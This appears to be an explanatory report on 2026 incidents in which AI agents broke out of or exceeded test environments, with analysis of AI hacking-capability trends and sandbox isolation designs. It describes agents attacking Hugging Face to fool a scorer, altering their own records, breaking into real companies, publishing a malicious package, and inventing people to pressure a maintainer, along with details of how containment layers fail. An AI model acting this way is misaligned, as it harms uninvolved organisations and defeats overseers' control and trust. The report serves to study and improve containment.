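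OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag that counts as proof of success in any of their tasks. They held off submitting it because they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without attacking Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test.

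### What the independent investigation could establish

METR's two investigators and their colleague from Redwood found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the main board between July 8 and July 13. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that had no part in starting the attack readily joined it. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

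The board also made the agents more capable together than any one of them was alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents with little time left agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but help the others. This is a problem for containment because OpenAI had designed its defenses for separate agents, but the cache had to be protected from a large group that kept notes.

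The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, with access to the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts. They estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant board activity, based on tracing a random sample of messages back to their senders. This makes the basic counts fairly reliable. The account of motives is less reliable because the transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. These analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught the analysing agents making errors, found them too ready to adopt the perspective of the agents they were studying, and could not rule out that they had lied. Some of the attacking agents had also altered small parts of their own records.

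OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which left out both the events of May and the break-in at OpenAI on July 19. The investigation also didn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators couldn't run the main model. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used that model. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free model use, and it admits that wanting companies to stay willing to invite investigators affected some of its judgement calls. The public still depends on OpenAI's own account for the June 27 decision and everything that happened inside OpenAI's network.

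### An open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in six of those runs, across three incidents. All three happened in environments run by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers. Claude's instructions ruled out an internet connection, but the machines had one because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

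In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. Irregular had invented a company for the exercise, and the real one had a website under the same name. When the model had difficulty reaching the simulated company, it found the real one and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

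In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

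Claude used weak passwords, pages with no login and other well-known openings, and didn't need a zero-day. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

Anthropic later revised its count to seven runs in four incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR, which will also investigate the incidents, Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. These included the fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incidents of similar severity.

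Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which was that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. On closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away good evidence that the internet was real. In repeated reruns from points in the Mythos 5 transcript, stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference, and only unambiguous evidence made the model stop. The research model may have stopped only by luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns. None of this changes the classification, because the agents went through a connection that someone had left open. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

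Other developers had used the same environment. OpenAI said on August 4 that one of its models, while running there, had exploited a basic flaw in a real website, then found and used credentials for the site. On August 5, Meta confirmed a similar case involving its model Muse Spark 1.1. Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration and gave few other details, but *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites a source who said that the model had changed the hacked company's internal systems. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive questioning the company's "sandboxing and containment architecture". The sandbox was Irregular's, although Meta had chosen to rely on it.

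Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed and involved no sandbox escape, according to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. Irregular's post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, traces the problem to a single scenario, in which a model plays a malicious employee trying to reach a database. Irregular's staff had checked the fictional company's name but missed the real website. This explains why several developers' models attacked that website, but not the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 addresses, which Anthropic says came from different scenarios. Those scenarios also had the open connection, so the name was only part of the problem.

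Irregular argues that a realistic test sometimes needs internet access, since real attackers have it. Testers still need to know whether that access is on. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. The post also reports that in recent internal evaluations using Anthropic's own sandbox tools, automated monitors found several misconfigurations that models had exploited, but no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources.

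### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked agents to break into a simulated network and deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 affected runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

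On July 28, three days after the first of these actions, an alert about unusual outgoing data led staff to the agents. The staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. No agent had tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. But AISI's instructions listed only the networks that agents were allowed to attack, and didn't say how they were allowed to use the open internet.

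Some of the instructions were also faulty and led the agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. Something similar had happened to OpenAI's agents, which had unsolved tasks, and to Claude, which had trouble reaching its simulated targets at Irregular. Checking that a task can be solved looks like an easy precaution, but it wouldn't be enough, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

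The mildest case involved Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Frontier Security, a US start-up, was testing the model's defensive skills without Moonshot's involvement, in a sandbox built with free software from AISI. The Next Web (2026) reports that Frontier expected the sandbox to block outside access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Kimi reached the code-hosting site GitHub, downloaded the test's answers and read them, but did not attack anyone.

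In eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Frontier's head, Yaron Singer, conceded that the sandbox had a leak but took Kimi's use of it as a sign of weak internal guardrails. AISI blamed the tester's configuration, according to Callahan. Both can be right, but AISI's point matters more for containment, because downloading a public file takes no special skill and closing the connection would have prevented it.

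### Escapes, misconfigurations and instructed tests

Only one of these cases was an escape that nobody had asked for. The AISI case fits none of the three classes because the testers had opened the connection on purpose.

| Case | When (2026) | Class | What gave way, and why | What the agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested by Anthropic | Disclosed in April | Instructed test | A restricted sandbox; the model had orders to break out and developed an exploit | The internet; no weights or internal systems |
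| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | May–July | Escape | The package cache, through several unknown flaws; also containers and the machines beneath them | 41 Hugging Face workers, four private repositories, an OpenAI research cluster |
| Claude models at Irregular | January–July | Misconfiguration | Nothing; the internet connection was open by mistake | Real organisations' systems, in seven known runs |
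| An OpenAI model at Irregular | Disclosed in August | Misconfiguration | Nothing; same test environment | A real website and credentials for it |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at Irregular | Disclosed in August | Misconfiguration | Nothing; same test environment | Another company's internal systems |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | July | None of the three: access allowed on purpose | Nothing; AISI had set no clear limits on use of the internet | Real people, GitHub and other public services |
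| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | Disclosed in August | Misconfiguration | Nothing; outgoing connections were open by mistake | Test answers on GitHub |

The cases above are not a complete list. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The cases above are also ones that somebody noticed and chose to publish, so their proportions are weak evidence of how common each class is.

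### How rare events add up over many runs

Anthropic's first count makes it possible to work out what a small risk means at the scale on which developers test. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Suppose that every run has this same probability *p* of ending in a break-in, and that the runs are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on any other. The chance that *n* runs all pass without a break-in is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is

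1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance of at least one incident is about 35% over 10,000 runs and about 99% over 100,000 runs. A developer could watch a thousand runs, see nothing wrong and still be almost certain to have an incident in a large testing programme.

The rate is unreliable. The search behind it missed at least one incident, and Anthropic hasn't said how many runs were in the set it overlooked. The rate also depends heavily on which runs are counted. Seven in 481 million transcripts would be about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. At AISI, where every run had internet access, the figure was 10 in 122, though AISI counted a broader range of misconduct.

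A bigger problem is the assumption that the runs were independent. Whether Claude could reach the internet depended on how somebody had set up the environment, so it was the same for every run in that environment.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose one test environment in twenty has an open connection, and a developer does all its 10,000 runs in a single environment. To keep the average at one break-in per 23,500 runs, the rate in a faulty environment has to be twenty times higher, or one in 1,175. The developer should expect no break-ins of this kind in a sound environment but eight or nine in a faulty one, where at least one is almost certain. The overall chance of an incident is about 5%, compared with 35% if the runs were independent. Raising the number of runs to 100,000 would leave it at 5%, because more runs don't make a sound environment faulty. Spreading those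 runs over ten separately built environments would raise it to about 40%, because each new environment could have the fault.

A shared fault thus makes incidents less frequent than the simple formula predicts, but more clustered. The real cases fit this pattern, since four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same company, and one faulty environment affected Claude as well as models from OpenAI and Meta. The three developers' disclosures are therefore much weaker evidence that current models are hard to contain than three unrelated failures would be. Clustering also makes prevention easier, because one check of an environment's network before the first run protects all the runs that follow. But a clean record in one environment is almost no evidence that another is secure.

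Runs can also affect one another directly. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. At OpenAI, if any one of more than a thousand agents found a way out, it could tell the others, so the defenders had to worry about both that agent and every agent that could read its messages.

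## How fast AI hacking ability is growing

Whether containment tools can keep up depends partly on how fast agents are getting better at hacking. Estimates of that rate vary a good deal between tests, because some tests are now too easy to show further progress and others include no defenders.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and their ceiling

A capture-the-flag task is a small, self-contained puzzle in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden flag. On OpenAI's set of these tasks, the score rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers a longer period and shows that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%.

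These scores can't go above 100%, so they stop measuring progress once models get close to that. OpenAI has since retired its capture-the-flag set for this reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In April, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had the model look for unknown flaws in real software instead.

Saturated tests also confused the public debate. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that the gap was hard to see on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. Some people who thought Mythos Preview was overhyped had also tested an earlier version.

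### Writing exploits for real software

One of the harder tests that followed is *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark OpenAI's agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face. It contains 520 flaws in ordinary programs, another 185 in the V8 JavaScript engine and another 193 in the Linux kernel. Each agent had two hours per task, with the developers' safety filters off. To succeed, an agent had to capture the flag, and a second AI agent had to confirm that it had used the intended flaw.

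The researchers first switched off standard defences, such as placing a program's memory at random addresses so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. They then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved:

| Model | Solved, defences off | Still solved, defences on | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
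| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |

This benchmark comes closer than most to testing whether AI hacking ability is improving faster than the tools meant to contain it. The defences are years old, and they still stopped most of the exploits that even the best model wrote. But the share they stopped fell with each stronger model in the table.

Anthropic's best result rose tenfold between Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Mythos Preview in April. That jump is a poor basis for extrapolation. Claude Opus 4.7, which is newer than Opus 4.6, solved only seven tasks because it often classified a flaw as unexploitable early on and stopped working on it.

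Agents also captured many flags using flaws other than the ones they were assigned. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which only 157 counted as successes, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it concluded that the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched the software for a new one. Wang and colleagues reasonably excluded these captures in order to compare models on the same flaws. But the total is the relevant number for containment, because an agent trying to get out of a sandbox can use any flaw it finds.

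Outright cheating distorts scores too. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers who count a cheated task as solved overstate the model's skill at that task, but if they count it as failed, they may miss a skill that matters more, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI now uses an updated ExploitGym with 869 tasks, which runs offline and doesn't let agents install packages during a run. These restrictions leave less room for cheating and give agents fewer ways to escape the test environment.

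### Task length and the doubling time

Another approach is to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. Researchers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, record how often the model succeeds, and calculate the task length at which it succeeds with a chosen probability, often 50%. This length is called the model's time horizon. It measures the human's working time, and the model may be much faster.

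AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses a stricter 80% success rate. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its length after *t* months is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *h*₀ is the horizon at the start and *d* is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI put *d* at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The UK government, citing AISI's work, has used a figure of about four months. These differences look small but compound quickly:

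| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 34-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |

AISI's February estimate covers the period since late 2024, most of which had already passed when AISI made its November estimate, so much of the revision concerns progress that had already happened. A security adviser quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* nonetheless called four months "twice the pace recorded just months ago", which makes it sound as if progress had suddenly doubled in speed.

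The faster rate doesn't depend on any single model. AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR's data on software engineering, a broader skill, imply 4.2 months over roughly the same period.

The next two models beat the trend. A four-month doubling time would have raised the horizon from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 to about an hour by May 2026. But in AISI's tests, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. AISI did not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and six tasks are too few to settle it. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, so the tests can't measure how much further either model could go.

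A fixed computing budget hides more of a strong model's ability than of a weak one's, so it probably makes growth look slower than it is. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so that it could compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. It also used a simple harness, and a better one would probably have raised the scores. When ExploitGym extended its time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

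The formula can also convert a lag between models into a difference in task length. In July 2026, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. With a four-month doubling time, the closed models could handle tasks about two to three and a half times as long as GLM-5.2 could. Limits on access to the strongest models therefore give defenders only a little more time.

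### From undefended networks to Zero Energy

Real attacks involve many steps across many machines. A cyber range is a simulated network where testers can observe such an attack from beginning to end. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company's network. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

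Both ranges were easy targets. The agents started with access to the network, and The Decoder reported at the time that there were no active defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real intruder has a much harder job because they have to avoid detection.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose security design AISI had reviewed against likely attacks. It has stronger controls and no planted way in, so an agent has to find a route the designers didn't know about. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem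 stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It also cautions that the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. All the runs also attacked the same network, so they are strong evidence that this network was vulnerable to this model but weaker evidence about other networks. Even so, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to dismiss, and the improvement since The Last Ones took less than eight months. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

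Some evidence suggests that active defenders would hinder AI attackers. On Irregular's own set of short challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion.

AISI hasn't published a Zero Energy result for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model for cybersecurity work, so the two companies' best models can't yet be compared on Zero Energy. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the model is better at discovering flaws and less inclined to break out of sandboxes in controlled tests. The sandbox finding concerns only the model's tendencies, so it is little evidence of how well the model could break out if told to.

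### The Critical threshold and Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses measurements like these to assign levels that determine which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.

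A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. A hardened system is one its makers have specially protected against attack.

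On August 7, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra was the first model to meet it. OpenAI's account suggests that the benchmarks alone would not have justified this conclusion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, but OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the material in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and then succeeded by recalling a different published one.

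OpenAI therefore collected 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

Stronger evidence came from supervised attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents, copies that work on parts of a task. The experts monitored the work for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. The experts then found that this build lacked some usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took 12 more hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

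Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The results may differ because OpenAI and Irregular meant different things by "hardened", or because OpenAI's experts gave the model more time and more subagents. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI is withholding the products' names and configuration details while the products may still be unpatched.

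The definition also requires "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI reports success against only one browser and one operating system in its expert-led tests. Calling Astra Critical was therefore a judgement on incomplete evidence, but a sensible one, because the label brings stricter safeguards and applying it too late could do great harm. AISI's Zero Energy result has since strengthened the case under the second condition, although that network had no defenders and so was not a fully hardened target.

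### From longer tasks to broken barriers

Progress in AI hacking matters most for barriers whose flaws take an expert days or weeks to find and exploit. With a four-month doubling time, models would go from an eight-hour horizon to a 40-hour one in only about nine months. Progress makes no difference when a misconfiguration, such as an open internet connection, takes almost no skill to use, and a longer horizon can't create a connection where there is none. The risk that a sandbox fails doesn't rise in proportion to task length, because a barrier may have no flaw that an agent can reach, whereas every task in a well-made test has a solution.

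Such barriers can fail even sooner. A time horizon describes tasks that a model completes at least half the time, but an agent in a large testing programme gets many attempts and needs only one success. Even a 1% chance per attempt makes a break-out about 95% likely over 300 independent attempts.

Testing the barriers themselves is more informative. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, a model receives the source code of 22 pieces of software inspired by those in the company's internal systems and tries to break them. GPT-5.6 Sol broke one and Astra broke ten. Astra's ten were four of the five runtimes (programs that execute code), five of the fourteen parsers (programs that read files) and one of the three egress proxies (programs that relay and filter outgoing traffic). All but one of the flaws in the test were zero-days.

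OpenAI notes that its security does not depend on these components alone. For example, its runtimes sit inside containers and hardened virtual machines, so breaking one would not by itself get an agent out. Three proxies are also too few to estimate how often such software would fail. But both models were tested on the same software, so the rise from one to ten is a real loss of protection in the outermost layer of defence an agent meets. How long that loss lasts depends on how quickly maintainers fix the flaws, which AI can also speed up. After the browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it had found.

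## Isolating the code an agent runs

What an agent gains by breaking a runtime depends on the layers of isolation around the runtime. These layers differ mainly in how much software the agent's code shares with the underlying machine. A program can calculate on its own, but to open a file, start another program or use the network, it has to make a system call, a request to the kernel. Linux has several hundred system calls. The code that handles them has full control of the machine, and a flaw in that code can give the same control to any program that makes the right request.

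### From filters to separate machines

The lightest kind of isolation runs the agent's code on the ordinary kernel and limits what the code can request. File permissions determine which accounts can read or change a file. A system-call filter refuses whole kinds of request, such as loading new code into the kernel. Filters take almost no computing power, but they are crude. Linux's standard filter can check a request's type and numerical arguments, but it can't read the name of the file a program is trying to open, so the kernel needs other rules to distinguish a project file from a password file.

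A container combines such limits with a private view of the machine, so the program inside has its own files, processes and network settings. But its system calls still go to the host's kernel, which also serves every other container on that machine.

gVisor, which Google develops, puts a substitute kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, is a program that handles the sandboxed code's system calls and makes far fewer kinds of call to the host's kernel itself. The Sentry runs outside the real kernel, in what programmers call user space, so gVisor is a user-space kernel.

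Programs compiled to WebAssembly, an instruction format originally designed for web browsers, can't make system calls directly. They can use only their own memory and the functions that a runtime supplies. If the runtime supplies no function for opening files, the program can't open any. The weak point is the runtime, which has to translate untrusted code into machine instructions without error. V8, the engine in which Astra found two zero-days, runs WebAssembly as well as JavaScript. WebAssembly is also a poor fit for coding agents, because much of the software they install is written for a full operating system.

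A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor keeps the microVM's memory separate from the host's. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, imitates the few devices the microVM needs, such as a disk and a network card. Amazon's cloud division developed Firecracker, a well-known monitor of this kind.

On a separate physical machine, the agent's code shares neither a kernel nor a monitor with anything valuable. An attacker can still target the network, the system that manages the machine, and the channel that carries the results out. Few laboratories could work this way all the time. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations, and a laboratory would have to wipe each machine between runs.

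### Opening a file in three kinds of sandbox

Suppose the agent that is fixing the online store's software runs a test, and the test opens a settings file.

In a container, the system call goes straight to the host's kernel. If there is a filter, it first checks whether programs in this container may open files at all. The kernel then looks up the name in the container's private file tree, checks the permissions and opens the file for the test.

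Under gVisor, the call stops at the Sentry, which does the lookup and the permission check in its own code. If the file exists only inside the sandbox, the host's kernel may not be involved in the decision. If the file is on the host, the Sentry or a helper process opens it with a separate request.

In a microVM, the guest's kernel handles a program's request to open a file, and it can grant access only to files that the guest has. The host never receives a request to open the settings file. At most, the monitor receives a request for certain blocks of the virtual disk, which it reads from a file on the host.

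| | Container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides whether the file opens | The host's kernel | The Sentry | The guest's kernel |
| What a flaw in that component exposes | The host and every container on it | The Sentry's process and the host system calls open to it | The one virtual machine |
| What still protects the host | Nothing in the sandbox | A filter on the Sentry, then the host's kernel | The monitor and the host's virtualisation code |

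The guest's kernel is a weaker obstacle than the table suggests. Some microVM products run the agent's code with administrator privileges in the guest, so an attacker can attack the monitor directly without first breaking through the guest's kernel.

### Five sandbox products compared

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products for running AI-generated code. They installed all five on one Linux server with default settings and probed them from inside. They then searched public records to see which flaws people had found in each engine, how fast fixes reached users and how thoroughly the makers tested their code. They did not try any real exploits and chose not to combine the results into a single ranking.

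| Product | Engine and type | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 | Published flaws in two years (could reach the host) | Engine version in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| daytona | runc, container | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |
| gvisor | gVisor, user-space kernel | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor, microVM | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for 471 days |
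| e2b, self-hosted | Firecracker, microVM | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | libkrun, microVM | 11 | 0 | 0 | Current |

The 14 risky features are parts of the kernel and its devices that past exploits have used. A reachable feature may not contain a flaw, and in a microVM the guest's kernel provides most of these features. The 11 that microsandbox exposes are much less alarming than daytona's 11, because code in daytona reaches them in the host's own kernel. The figure for arrakis is high partly because a default setting lets programs in the guest create their own virtual machines.

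The filter on the component that talks to the host is a better guide to what an attacker could do after breaking the first layer. Firecracker's filter allows 55 kinds of system call and the Sentry's allows 84, while the standard filter in Docker, the popular container software, always allows 361. The libkrun monitor has no filter. Neither do daytona's containers, because daytona starts every container in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's filter and several other protections, which users can't restore without changing the source code. This makes daytona a poor representative of containers in general, since a carefully configured container would have done better on several of these measures.

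The leaks are mostly useful for reconnaissance. A program inside daytona could read the host's processor model, kernel version and disk serial numbers. The kernel version and the processor's microcode revision together indicate which known flaws the host may still have.

The counts of past flaws are too small to rank the engines. Software that more people examine also collects more reports, so libkrun's count of zero may only mean that nobody has looked hard, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat it as unmeasured. The type of flaw is more informative. All four flaws in runc could let code reach the host, while none of the three in gVisor could. Three of the runc flaws came from a kind of mistake that had recurred for years. The microVM engines had three flaws in total that could let code reach the host, all published in 2026, although nobody had published a complete working escape for the most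 severe ones. Over the same two years, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws. A container exposes its host to every one of these that an ordinary program can trigger.

### Patches that don't arrive

Slow repair by the engines' makers was not the problem. The makers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, and Google fixed gVisor's recent flaws 165 to 458 days before announcing them.

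The delays arose in the products built on the engines. The arrakis developers stopped updating their version of Cloud Hypervisor in February 2025 and missed the next 12 releases, two of which repaired serious flaws. The self-hosted version of e2b still used a Firecracker version from April 2025, so a flaw that might allow an escape stayed open for at least 44 days after Firecracker's developers had repaired it. E2B's cloud customers can't tell which version they are using. But daytona, which has the weakest isolation of the five, received its fixes on time through Docker.

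Running outdated software is riskier against an AI agent than it was against most human intruders. A published fix shows where the flaw was, and turning a known flaw into an exploit is the skill ExploitGym measures. On July 19, agents at OpenAI escaped a container through a kernel flaw that was already public.

Finding the next flaw before attackers do is harder. One common method is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks. Of the five engines, only gVisor has continuous fuzzing with results the public can follow. Cloud Hypervisor's source code includes 18 fuzzing programs, but the project's automatic checks compile them without running them. Its most serious recent flaw was in a component that one of these programs covers, but a member of the Qubes OS security team found the flaw in a manual audit.

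gVisor was the only product that met the study's standard for resisting escapes without reservations. This is a good argument for gVisor over a neglected microVM, though not over a well-maintained one with a strict filter. The study also assumes one operator running hostile code on their own machines, and it leaves out attacks on the systems that manage the sandboxes. OpenAI's agents attacked exactly such a system in July.

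### What stronger isolation costs

Virtual machines used to be slow to start, which is one reason developers moved to containers. MicroVMs have mostly solved that problem. The Firecracker project reports that a microVM can start in less than 125 milliseconds, according to Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*. That is less than 0.002% of a two-hour ExploitGym attempt.

Start-up time matters more when a system constantly creates sandboxes. A video of an OpenAI engineer, Bhardwaj, giving a talk on this kind of system appeared days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. According to The Stack, Bhardwaj described long-running agents that researchers can save, restore and branch, and new sandboxes that start rapidly as a model searches for a solution. Bhardwaj also warned that "system tricks can cover performance issues, but they cannot hide security breaches".

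Once a sandbox is running, how much it slows a program depends on what the program does. gVisor adds work to every system call, so it slows a program that opens thousands of small files much more than one that mostly does calculations. In a microVM, the guest's kernel handles most system calls. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran the same data-analysis job 100 times in each sandbox, gVisor's Sentry made about 1.3 million system calls to the host and Firecracker made about 17,000. These counts reflect how the two designs divide work between the sandbox and the host, but they don't measure speed or safety.

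gVisor also costs some compatibility. It doesn't implement every Linux feature, and a program that needs a missing one, such as a fast method of reading and writing files called io_uring, gets an error. A microVM runs a real Linux kernel and avoids most of these problems, but it needs a host with hardware support for virtual machines. For some cyber evaluations there is no choice. ExploitGym's kernel tasks require a real Linux kernel as the target, and gVisor doesn't contain one.

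### What coding agents use

Coding agents on a developer's own computer mostly rely on the lightest methods, because they need the developer's real files and tools. By late 2025, OpenAI's Codex ran commands in a sandbox by default, using filters built into macOS and Linux. The sandbox let commands change files in the project folder but blocked network access. Users could allow it, or turn off both the sandbox and all approval requests with a single option. Cursor had a similar default on Macs.

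Anthropic's Claude Code gained a sandbox in October 2025, but users had to turn it on. Without it, the program asked for permission before running most commands, and users could turn these requests off. Permission requests don't isolate the code, since an approved command runs with all of the user's rights. They also depend on the user reading each one carefully, which becomes unlikely after the first few dozen.

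Isolating an agent was harder on Windows. According to InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026), OpenAI found that no single Windows mechanism suited an autonomous agent, so it built a custom sandbox and had to balance security against convenience. The same agent can therefore have different protection on laptops with different operating systems.

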